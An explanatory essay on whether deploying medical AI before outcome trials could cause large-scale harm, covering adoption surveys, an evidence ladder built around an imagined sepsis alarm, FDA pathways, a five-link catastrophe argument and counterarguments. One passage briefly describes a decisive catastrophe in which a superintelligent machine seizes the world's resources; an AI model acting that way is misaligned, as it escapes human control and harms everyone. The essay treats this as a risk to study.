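# Deploying AI in medicine before its safety is established: could early reliance cause large-scale harm?

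## What medical AI does today and what it takes to show that it is safe

Medical AI is software built by machine learning that informs or makes decisions about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or care. In machine learning, a computer derives rules from large numbers of examples, such as old X-rays with the diagnosis attached, instead of a developer writing them by hand. For years most of this software did narrow jobs like measuring a tumour on a scan. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that answer in words. They have since extended medical AI to note-writing, advice to doctors and use in private homes.

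Much medical AI software went into routine use before anyone had studied whether patients do better with it. This is called premature deployment, which means using a tool routinely before studies in real care show that its benefits outweigh its harms. Whether this could cause very large-scale harm is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what the tools do, how many people rely on them and what kind of evidence supports them.

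### The kinds of tool and how widely people use them

Risk predictors work inside the electronic patient record. They combine a patient's age, pulse, blood results and other entries into a score for the chance of some event. A common one warns ward staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their records system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. That count includes predictions about billing and scheduling as well as illness.

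Image readers mark or measure what they detect in a scan, such as by outlining a possible tumour for a radiologist to check. The closest usage figure is from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which 17% of doctors reported using AI for "assistive diagnosis" of any sort, up from 12% in 2024. That figure is an average over all specialties, but these tools are concentrated in radiology. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) report in *FDA Oversight*, a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center, that radiology accounted for 77% of the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, had listed by July 2025.

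Note-taking software, or an ambient scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the record of it. Later decisions depend on that record, although the software itself gives no advice. Adoption can be quick. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes one academic health system that offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes included its output. In a national survey by the American Medical Association, 28% of the doctors surveyed used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes.

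Clinicians also use language models as advisers. The best known in the United States is OpenEvidence, which The New York Times, in *Have a Thorny Medical Question* (2026), described as essentially a chatbot for medicine. The newspaper cited a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, in which 45% said they used the app. The American Medical Association asked doctors about a task rather than a product, and found that 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. This use grew faster than any other in the survey.

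Members of the public also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for health information, with no clinician present. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May 2026 that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The Pew Research Center, which framed the question differently, found in October 2025 that about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, while about 85% got it from health care providers, as PBS reported.

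The newest tools prescribe medication, as in Utah, where state-approved pilots let software renew some prescriptions and issue a few new ones without a doctor's visit. Software like this can become an autonomous system, meaning medical AI whose decisions take effect without a clinician approving them first. Sepsis warnings, image readers and OpenEvidence are clinical decision support, which advises a clinician about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them.

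In early 2026, 72% of doctors in an American Medical Association survey had at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

### The ladder of evidence

Researchers can test a medical tool in several ways, from cheap and quick to slow and costly, and each measures something different. Suppose, for example, that a company sells a sepsis alarm that runs on a language model. Every hour it processes each inpatient's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse if its score passes a threshold. A hospital considering buying it admits 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 develop sepsis.

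The easiest test to run is an exam-style benchmark. The company gives the underlying model several hundred multiple-choice questions about sepsis, and it gets 95% right. This shows that the model can produce correct medical facts when a question contains everything needed to answer it. It cannot show whether the alarm would pick out a septic patient from a real chart, with missing entries, text copied from earlier notes and blood results that arrive three hours late.

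Next comes a test on past records. The company runs the alarm over last year's admissions, where the outcome is already known, and counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alarm | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stays silent, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. A nurse who hears the alarm needs to know its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, which is 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. About seven in ten alarms are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it nineteen to one, so even a 10% error rate among them produces 950 false alarms.

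The same software can therefore have a different predictive value when the patients change. In a hospital where only 1% of admissions develop sepsis, the same alarm would flag 80 of 100 septic patients and 990 of the 9,900 others. Its predictive value drops to 7.5%, or one true alarm in about thirteen. Testing on a group with a larger share of septic patients raises the predictive value. If the company tests the alarm on 500 septic and 500 healthy patients, it gets 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, and can advertise a predictive value of 89%.

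A test on past records has other limits. If doctors had already started antibiotics for 240 of the 400 patients whom the alarm flagged, staff would have learned something new about only 160 people, and there would have been more than eight alarms for every such patient. A tool may also look better on records from its developer's own hospitals than it would elsewhere, and outside researchers did find much weaker results for a sepsis model from the records company Epic than Epic had reported. Finally, nobody acted on these alarms, so the test cannot show what acting on them would do.

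Studies using written cases test how clinicians respond to an alarm. Researchers might give fifty doctors twenty case descriptions each, show the alarm's output for a random half, and compare the decisions. They can also deliberately include wrong outputs, which would be unethical with real patients, to measure how often doctors follow them. But reading a page of relevant facts with nothing else to do is easier than working on a ward, where a nurse may have eight patients and be responding to the fifth alarm since midnight.

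That requires testing the tool in live care. A careful hospital first runs the alarm silently, scoring patients without alerting staff, to check whether its sensitivity holds up on current data. Then it switches the alerts on and measures how many arrive per shift, how many of them staff dismiss, and whether antibiotics start sooner. These are measures of process, and a study can record them accurately without showing anything about patients' health. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reported a study of ambient scribes that followed five US hospitals for more than two years and found 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show whether the notes were accurate enough to keep patients safe.

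An outcome trial measures what happens to patients, not only whether the tool's answers are right, and is ideally randomised. Researchers would randomly choose which wards use the alarm and count deaths in the wards with and without it. Randomisation matters because sepsis deaths may fall for other reasons, such as a mild winter or a new head nurse. The count should include all deaths, not only those from sepsis, because 950 false alarms also lead to needless antibiotics and take attention from other patients.

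Such trials are rare partly because they need so many patients. Suppose 20% of septic patients die and the alarm would cut this to 18%, saving ten lives a year at this hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a trial needs roughly 6,000 septic patients in each group. If 5% of admissions are septic, that takes 240,000 admissions, or twenty-four years of the hospital's intake. A trial that assigns whole wards instead of single patients needs even more. Many hospitals would have to take part, and by the time they finished, the company might have replaced the language model inside the alarm, so the result would apply to an older product.

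Even a good trial misses rare harms. A fault that injures one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear among 3,000 trial patients. The last step is therefore post-market surveillance, which means monitoring a product's performance and harms once it is in use. This can detect rare faults and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or habits change. If the hospital changes its laboratory system and sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, the alarm will miss 200 septic patients a year instead of 100. To ward staff, each missed case looks like an ordinary late diagnosis. Finding the fault requires continually comparing alarms with final diagnoses, and working out how many deaths it caused also requires a comparison group.

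AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, advises hospitals to compare a tool's live performance with the vendor's figures. It also suggests that clinicians ask whether anyone has evaluated the tool "for its impact on clinical outcomes". According to ASTP, most hospitals that used predictive AI checked models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after installation, but fewer did so for all or most of their models.

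### How a product reaches patients in the United States

American law does not require every tool to meet all these levels of evidence. What a maker must prove depends first on whether the product is a medical device. Software is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. Sandalow and colleagues explain that a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside FDA's authority, but the same tool could fall within it if it suggested a diagnosis. Some developers avoid review by not making explicit medical claims.

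Congress narrowed the category in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the software that the 21st Century Cures Act took out of it: administrative programs, general wellness products, electronic patient records, programs that store or transfer data, and some clinical decision support. To qualify for the last exclusion, decision support has to meet four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it relaxed in January 2026. The software

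- must not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment;
- must work from medical information, such as the patient's record or published guidelines;
- must offer recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
- must let that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

A program that lists treatment options for kidney failure, and shows the guidelines and patient data behind them, can meet all four criteria. The imagined alarm cannot meet them all, and FDA gives almost exactly this case as an example of a device. Software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm supports a time-critical decision, and it outputs a specific diagnosis rather than a set of options to weigh.

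The alarm's maker would then take one of three main routes to market. Premarket approval, for high-risk devices, requires independent proof that the product is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that resemble nothing on the market. Most makers use the third route, 510(k), and show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* calls this standard comparative, though the agency still reviews safety and performance data, including clinical data where it considers them appropriate. Sandalow and colleagues note that the route often requires no clinical trial. So if a similar sepsis alarm were already on sale, the new one might reach wards with evidence from past records alone.

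The Congressional Research Service reported that FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, most of them through the 510(k) pathway. IntuitionLabs, a software firm, counted 1,614 entries on FDA's list in September. Of these, 96% came through 510(k) and 21 entries through premarket approval.

None of the devices FDA had authorised by June appears to have been built on generative AI, which includes language models. The language-model advisers and chatbots that doctors and the public were quickly taking up had therefore reached them without FDA's premarket review. In a discussion paper open for comment until October 2026, the agency has begun to consider what such a review would involve, suggesting a sequence of benchmark tests, "clinical confirmation" that the device performs as intended, and monitoring in proportion to risk.

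### Three scales of harm

People who argue about medical AI often use the word "harm" for events of very different sizes. Individual harm is injury to one patient or a few. An example would be a woman with sepsis getting her antibiotics six hours late because an alarm failed to go off. Clinicians have long experience of errors on this scale, with and without computers.

Large-scale harm means that a common cause kills or seriously injures thousands of people or more. The sepsis alarm could in principle cause harm on this scale too. Suppose 300 hospitals of the same size use it and a faulty update lowers its sensitivity from 80% to 60% in all of them. The alarm would miss 30,000 more septic patients a year, and if the delay in treatment killed one in ten of them, the fault would cause 3,000 deaths.

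A catastrophe is larger still. It means harm to millions of people, or damage to health systems or society that cannot be repaired within years. No plausible failure of one sepsis alarm would cause harm close to that scale. A catastrophe would require failures across many tools at once, or a loss that outlasts the faulty software, such as a generation of doctors who can no longer work without it. It need not have a single cause or a specific starting date.

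## The case that early reliance could lead to catastrophe

People who fear a catastrophe from medical AI usually have a slower process in mind than one faulty sepsis alarm. Hospitals come to rely on many tools whose effects nobody has measured, and gradually lose the ability to notice the damage or to work without the software. At its strongest, the argument is a chain of five links:

1. Tools enter care without proof that patients benefit.
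2. Their apparent success lowers the standard for the next tools.
3. Human checks on the tools weaken.
4. Shared models make errors correlated, which means that different users make mistakes on the same cases and the mistakes do not cancel out.
5. Doctors and regulators notice the harm late, and by then care depends on the tools.

The full chain combines the work of several authors. Each defends only part of it, and most of them never predict a catastrophe.

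### How each link leads to the next

The first step in the argument, that medical AI is deployed before its safety is established, has broad support. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon wrote in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that no regulator was seriously considering drug-style trials for AI before it goes on sale, and that testing outside the clinic does not establish that a tool is safe. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026), who study clinical safety at the University of Maryland, write that the FDA's January guidance could let many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories reach clinics without the agency's review. The earlier policy would probably have required that review. They also welcome much of the change, because patients may get better advice and easier refills at little cost.

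Without an outcome trial, a hospital tends to judge a tool by whether anything has visibly gone wrong. Missed sepsis cases look like ordinary late diagnoses, so the sepsis alarm can seem to work even if it doesn't. Suppose the company then offers a program that also chooses the antibiotic, and managers ask for less proof because they remember three years without visible problems with the alarm. This is normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard come to seem acceptable because they have not yet caused visible harm.

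In a 2018 blog post, summarised by the blogger treszkai, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner described a similar progression in medical AI, from processing images to sorting patients by urgency and then to making diagnoses by itself. An earlier generation of tools, for computer-aided detection, had disappointed, leading doctors to call back more patients for further tests without finding more cancers. The FDA had nonetheless just approved software from the company IDx that screens for eye disease with no clinician involved. Oakden-Rayner saw a large benefit in this software, since about half of people with diabetes do not get regular enough screening, but objected to the lack of clinical testing. Britain's National Health Service was also using a phone app from the company Babylon that told people whether to go to hospital. In one case the app gave a non-lethal diagnosis with 90% confidence and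 never offered the lethal one that most doctors commenting on Twitter had suggested.

Oakden-Rayner asked whether medicine was "racing towards an AI event on the scale of elixir sulfanilamide" or thalidomide. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how elixir sulfanilamide, a badly prepared antibiotic, poisoned more than 100 people in the United States in 1937, when no law governed the safety of such drugs. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. Only thalidomide caused large-scale harm, and neither drug came close to harming millions. Each was a single product whose victims doctors could eventually trace. It would be much harder to trace the people harmed by an AI tool whose mistakes look ordinary.

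Lower standards then make it harder for staff to catch those mistakes. Once a hospital runs a dozen tools, its staff have more outputs to check and less information about where each tool fails. If the tools are usually right, most checks find no error, and a nurse with eight patients may spend the time on other work. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Over the years, staff may also lose the skill that checking requires (deskilling), and trainees who have always worked with the software may never acquire it (never-skilling).

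Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, while the software flags the same spot as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the output could lead to needless and possibly harmful treatment, while a doctor who overrules it must document the reasons and reassure the patient, who comes to harm if the software was right. Toro-Tobon concludes that patients cannot count on the clinician as a failsafe. *Who's really in the loop?*, an essay in The Lancet, similarly argues that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the software's output.

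Human supervision is an even weaker check on autonomous systems. Goodman and Morgan compare the supervisor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. The software has to detect that a case is beyond its ability and call a doctor, and AI is much worse at that than at passing medical exams.

Weak checks do more damage when many hospitals run the same software. In the earlier example, a faulty update makes an alarm miss 30,000 more septic patients a year across 300 hospitals. Suppose one in ten patients whom staff don't spot in time dies from the delay. If nurses and doctors spot 80% of the missed patients unaided, 600 die a year. If they have come to depend on the alarm and spot only 20%, 2,400 die. Staff who all defer to one model also miss the same kind of patient everywhere, whereas unaided staff in different hospitals miss different patients.

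Correlated errors can in turn delay discovery, because they leave no unaffected hospitals for comparison. If sepsis deaths rise in one hospital while its neighbours' stay level, someone will ask why, but a slow rise in all 300 hospitals looks like a sicker population. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) warned that hospitals might entirely miss some AI errors "without proactive investigation". Goodman and Morgan expect that, without independent research, careful review may come only after patients have suffered harm. By then a hospital may have cut the staff who used to do the work, so switching off the software would injure patients too. Late discovery also strengthens the first link, because until someone finds the harm, the tool's apparently clean record helps the next product into use.

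The last two links get their fullest treatment in *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026), a preprint since published in the journal *Future Internet*. Its starting point is that a model built into the records systems of hundreds of hospitals has become part of the infrastructure of care. Each hospital that installs the model inherits the vendor's testing, alarm thresholds and blind spots, and sees only its own share of the failures. The preprint draws on two cases, an X-ray reader that had learned to recognise hospitals as well as pneumonia and the Epic sepsis model that did worse in outside tests. From them it derives five properties of what it calls systemic risk:

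- a tool can affect many patients before anyone recognises a problem;
- faults spread through shared vendors and copied ways of working;
- some patients and hospitals are more vulnerable than others;
- recognition comes late, and deskilling may outlast the tool;
- no single hospital can manage the problem alone.

The preprint also comes closest to arguing for the second link in a medical setting. It lists the "normalization of automation" and shifts in trust among causes of failure that "compound and reinforce one another".

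The preprint's proposed remedies are based on how health authorities plan for epidemics. Independent teams would test important tools in several different hospitals before use. A pilot network of five to ten health systems would then pool performance data, with thresholds set in advance for pausing a tool, and vendors and hospitals would investigate failures together. The preprint acknowledges that the comparison with epidemics is limited, since software faults reach patients through purchasing and installation, not from person to person. It also claims much less than the full chain requires. It gives no estimate of national harm, since neither case shows how many injuries the model itself caused, and its proposals assume that preparation can contain such failures.

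### From clinical error to catastrophe

Some doctors have written about AI as a threat to human existence, but clinical mistakes were not their main concern. *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues, 2023), an analysis in *BMJ Global Health*, is the best-known example. It describes three threats from the misuse of existing kinds of AI: control and manipulation of people, more lethal and dehumanised weapons, and the loss of human work. The fourth threat, the existential one, is self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn the full range of human tasks and make itself more capable. The paper calls for a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI, which would not remove clinical tools such as sepsis alarms from use.

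In their analysis, McCoy and colleagues do mention that AI errors could harm patients, in a passage that the news site Common Dreams quoted at length. Their example is a pulse oximeter, a device that measures blood oxygen, which gave readings that were too high for people with darker skin and so led to undertreatment. This is a weak example for medical AI, because ordinary pulse oximeters that use no machine learning have the same fault. A reader could easily take the Irish Times headline *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) for a warning about hospitals, but the harm to millions that the article describes comes through manipulation, autonomous weapons and the mental health effects of mass unemployment.

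McCoy came closer to the five-link argument in remarks reported by Advisory Board (2023), a health care research firm. McCoy warned that AI could weaken doctors' independent judgement and skills, that its speed and scale could make clinical errors worse, and that health professionals risked "surrendering epistemic authority to machines", or letting software determine what counts as known. These remarks support the third and fourth links, though McCoy did not explain how these losses would lead to catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) listed unsafe recommendations and bias among the harms of current systems, but again attributed the threat to human survival to AGI.

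In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a machine far more intelligent than people seizes the world's resources to pursue some trivial goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until it collapses after an event that a healthier society would have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

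In Kasirzadeh's account, a disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections, and grows as systems build on each other's faulty output or take in their own errors as input. Partial recoveries along the way can hide a general decline. Past some threshold, the whole network changes state. In a hospital, the disturbance might be a wrong diagnosis that note-taking software writes into a patient's record. A risk predictor then uses the entry as data, a language model repeats it in a summary, and the next doctor reads three documents that seem to agree.

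Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario is set in 2040 and has little to do with medicine. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, governments fail to coordinate and regional conflicts become wars. Healthcare appears only as one of several systems that AI failures disrupt. The five-link argument applies the scenario's structure to a single sector, which Kasirzadeh does not do.

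One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor thresholds and warning signs, but accepts that researchers still need methods for finding those thresholds. The scenario is a coherent account of how a collapse could happen, without an estimate of how likely one is. The medical argument does not depend on an outcome as severe as the end of civilisation. If the accumulative view is right, catastrophe builds up from present injuries, which weakens the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from those injuries.

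### Three different disasters

The five links in the argument lead to hidden harm and a health system that depends on the tools causing it. People who fear what comes next often fail to distinguish between a large death toll, the breakdown of a health system, and a society that no longer checks what AI tells it. The argument needs a further premise to reach each of these outcomes.

A large death toll requires errors that are frequent enough to add up and inconspicuous enough to continue. A review of the ethics literature, *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, cites the concern that one error in a system used throughout healthcare could harm thousands of patients. Harming millions is much harder. The preprint on preparedness suggests multiplying the number of people exposed by the share whom the fault harms, and then by how severe or lasting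 the harm is. If a language model advised on 500 million consultations a year and caused one extra serious injury per 1,000, it would harm a million people in two years. At one per 100,000, it would take 200 years. Anyone making this argument therefore has to show that a fault at the higher rate could go unnoticed for two years among everything else that goes wrong in medicine.

For reliance on AI to break down a health system, many hospitals would have to lose their tools at about the same time and have nothing to fall back on. This could happen even if the tools were perfectly accurate, because a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy could make them unavailable. If a hospital network that reads 1,000 scans a day with AI has let half its radiologists go, and the remaining staff can read only 500 a day without the software, an outage would leave a backlog of 15,000 scans after a month. Training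 a radiologist takes about a decade, so a country in this position could not quickly hire enough replacements. A network that had kept its radiologists would get through the same outage with some overtime.

People would lose the habit of checking AI only if what doctors and patients learn in clinics carries over to the rest of life and survives the occasional scandal. Nobody has to be injured for this to happen. Good tools might even erode the habit faster than bad ones, because checking them so rarely turns up an error, and in that case outcome trials before deployment would not prevent the loss. For the loss to lead to catastrophe, some later AI system would also have to give dangerous advice that people follow when they should have refused it. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario does not show how this could happen, because fabricated media have made people in it distrustful, whereas the worry here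 is that people trust machines too much.

### How the odds multiply

An argument with many uncertain steps can be less probable than it sounds. If each of the five links has a 50% chance of holding, regardless of whether the others hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%.

But the case for catastrophe rests on the claim that the links are not independent. If so, the chance that all five hold is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later link given that all the links before it hold. Suppose the first link has a 50% chance, and each later link has an 80% chance if the one before it holds and a 20% chance if it does not. Each link still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%.

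| Assumption | Chance that all five links hold |
|---|---|
| Independent links, 50% each | 3% |
| First link certain, the other four independent at 50% | 6% |
| First link 50%, each later link 80% if the one before it holds | 20% |
| As in the row above, but the fifth link only 20% if the fourth holds | 5% |

These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. The second row is for readers who think the first link is already a fact, given how many tools entered routine use without outcome trials. The last row allows for the possibility that correlated errors make late discovery less likely. A slow loss of accuracy in 300 hospitals may be hard to see, but people will probably notice sooner if the same alarm fails in all of them on the same morning than if it fails in one. Lowering the chance of late discovery is enough to cut the result from 20% to 5%.

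The result also depends on how many links the story is divided into. Ten independent links at 50% each give about 0.1%, even if they describe the same events as the five. The links are also matters of degree, since human checks can weaken a little or a lot. And each particular disaster requires its own further premise. If that premise has a 10% chance once all five links hold, the 20% in the table becomes 2%, and the 3% becomes 0.3%.

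## The case that the risk is serious but manageable by ordinary means

A person can take seriously every step by which medical AI might cause a catastrophe and still not expect it to happen, because stopping any one step would prevent it. Medicine has long experience stopping some of these steps. Regulators demand more evidence for a heart valve than for a bandage, surgeons try new operations under supervision, and manufacturers withdraw products that turn out to injure people. On this view, hospitals should treat AI the same way, with evidence and oversight in proportion to risk.

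Developers and hospitals have already tested some medical AI in ordinary randomised trials, without any special regime for AI. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, the cardiologist Topol (2026) cites those trials as proof that AI has made the reading of medical images more accurate, and counts this as the technology's most significant contribution to medicine so far.

### A decision procedure for hospitals

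*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, *Bioethics*, 2026) proposes a procedure that a hospital can follow before it adopts an AI tool. The test case is Consent-GPT, an imagined chatbot that explains the operation to patients in the weeks before surgery and seeks their consent.

The hospital first checks the tool's technical robustness, meaning whether there is a scientific reason to expect it to work. Expert opinion or strong evidence from outside medicine can be enough at this stage, without proof that the tool is safe and effective in practice. Consent-GPT passes partly because a language model in a randomised trial gave patients information comparable in quality to a doctor's.

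Staff next assess feasibility. They look for anything that could make the tool fail in use, such as old equipment, poor training, biased data or unclear legal responsibility, and check what regulators require. A problem they can reduce is not a reason to reject the tool. Consent-GPT would be easy to install, since patients could use it on their own devices, but it might serve some groups worse than others. Allen and colleagues add that doctors' explanations can also be inaccurate or biased, so the hospital should not hold the chatbot to a standard that no human meets.

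The hospital then weighs harms against benefits and checks that neither falls unfairly on one group of patients. Consent-GPT could give patients more time to understand their choices and free surgeons for harder conversations. It could also misstate a risk, steer a patient towards a decision, or miss signs that someone is agreeing under pressure. If the balance is unclear, the hospital consults a wide range of experts. It rejects the tool if they agree that it should not be used, but may go ahead if they reasonably disagree, which favours adoption.

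The size and uncertainty of the risk also decide how much supervision and research the tool needs:

| Category | Examples | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: no risk beyond what current practice accepts | Discharge summaries, reading scans | Start directly, then monitor |
| Innovative: a moderate departure from practice | Emergency triage, allocating donor livers | Ethics committee approval, human oversight, and a comparison with usual care, such as a randomised trial |
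| Experimental: a large departure from practice | Choosing embryos for IVF | Ethics committee approval, human oversight, and early studies of safety and usefulness |

Allen and colleagues consider Consent-GPT innovative. At first the surgeon would review every consent conversation, and later only those that the software, a clinician or the patient had flagged as difficult. Patients could refuse the chatbot and talk to a clinician. The hospital would also check whether the tool was worth its cost, though it could not be certain until it had used the tool.

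The procedure would largely prevent premature deployment of innovative and experimental tools, because the hospital would produce the missing evidence while using them. Nobody would have to explain how the model reaches its answers. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, and Allen and colleagues think good evidence about results should be enough for software too. The later stage of supervision is less reassuring, because if surgeons review only flagged conversations, they will miss any confident false statement that nobody flags. Goodman and Morgan had this weakness in mind when they compared the supervisor to a school principal.

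### What the formula does with weak evidence

To put a size on harms and benefits, Allen and colleagues multiply three quantities: how probable an outcome is, how much it matters, and how uncertain those two estimates are. They use the same product for both sides:

- risk = probability of harm × severity × uncertainty
- expected benefit = probability of benefit × value × uncertainty

Their diagram defines uncertainty as 1 divided by confidence, where confidence lies between 0 and 1, so a confidence of 0.25 gives an uncertainty of 4. This is a sensible precaution for harms, since a poorly understood danger counts for more. But it has the wrong effect for benefits, because a tool's expected benefit grows as the evidence that it helps gets weaker.

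Suppose that half the patients who use Consent-GPT understand their operation better, and one in 50 receives seriously wrong information. If the hospital counts each better-informed patient as a benefit of 2 points and each seriously misinformed patient as a harm of 20, the average benefit per patient is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point and the average harm is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, before any adjustment for uncertainty.

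| Confidence in the estimates | Harm, as written | Benefit, as written | Benefit multiplied by confidence instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for both | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 for benefit, 0.25 for harm | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 for both | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

When the evidence on both sides is poor, the benefit looks much larger than the harm and the hospital goes ahead. A good trial then confirms the estimated benefit exactly, but the hospital has to reject the tool because the better evidence lowers the figure for the benefit from 4.0 to 1.25. When confidence is equal on both sides, uncertainty cancels out, and the benefit is two and a half times the harm whether the evidence is poor or excellent.

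Multiplying the benefit by confidence, as in the last column, fixes this, because the hospital would then wait until it had good evidence about both. Allen and colleagues probably intend this, since the rest of their procedure calls for more caution where evidence is thin. They also set no numerical cut-offs, leave the weighing to discussion among clinicians, and classify Consent-GPT without calculating anything. The flaw would matter to a hospital that applied the formula literally, or that wanted a tool and needed a number to justify it.

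The formula has no term for how many hospitals share a tool, which is a bigger gap for the argument about catastrophe. Each of 300 hospitals could reasonably find the sepsis alarm acceptable for its own patients without considering that one faulty update would affect all 300 at once. Allen and colleagues list deskilling and large-scale harm from misuse among the ethical concerns about AI, but don't explain how a single hospital should weigh them.

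### How slowly medicine adopts AI

The gap would matter less if each tool spread slowly enough that someone usually found its faults before hundreds of hospitals were using it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They argue that benefits and harms arrive when people use a technology, not when someone invents it, so institutions have time to respond. They predict that adoption will stay slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because of "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" that regulators such as the FDA often enforce.

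Narayanan and Kapoor's medical example is the Epic sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. They think faults like this explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but the adoption of this one suggests otherwise. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had installed it since 2017, with no FDA review beforehand and no central monitoring afterwards.

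In 2025 and 2026, AI has been adopted faster for some medical tasks than for others. US doctors' use of it to summarise research has tripled since 2024, while their use of it for diagnosis has grown much more slowly. Note-taking software has also spread quickly. Two-thirds of hospitals on Epic's records system had such tools by January 2026, if an industry figure repeated in the blog post *The deployment has already happened* is right. One speaker in an American Medical Association discussion called the pace of adoption "so unlike us in medicine".

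Narayanan and Kapoor responded to such figures in 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that access to a tool is weak evidence of how often people use it and for what. Surveys that find most doctors use AI include doctors who only have it transcribe dictation. Malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. The health system that introduced a scribe on a single day supports part of this argument, since most visit notes still contained none of its output two months later.

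The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's prediction of slow adoption has held up reasonably well for diagnosis and badly for advice. A doctor who reads a chatbot's summary of treatment guidelines still makes the decision, but a wrong dose in the summary can reach the patient. Device regulation has so far done little to slow the use of chatbots for medical advice, and people who consult one at home have no doctor whose licence is at stake. The essay calls the adoption rate "a key metric to track" because regulators could intervene too late if a dangerous use spread very fast.

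The essay also compares cars with social media. After a crash, investigators can often trace the failure to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still dispute which harms social media has caused, and regulators have been slow to act. Like the car industry, medicine has long-established safety standards. But a missed sepsis case that looks like an ordinary late diagnosis is more like the harms of social media, because its cause is hard to establish. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary regulation is weakest where nobody can tell what caused an injury. They regard gradual social damage from AI as unlikely to threaten human survival but "still extremely serious".

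### Why doctors stay in charge

Slow adoption is easier to defend for autonomous systems. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 about "agentic" AI, which companies promote as able to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Nearly every participant said that current systems need human oversight, and one described them as "0% autonomous". One program had cut the time clinicians needed to adjust brain stimulators from fifteen minutes per patient to five, but a clinician still reviewed its settings before they took effect.

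The interviewees gave practical reasons for this. Clinicians remain legally responsible for what happens to the patient, and they want software that gives the same answer to the same question. One participant had repeatedly asked a system which clinical trials a particular patient could join, and it sometimes listed four and sometimes none.

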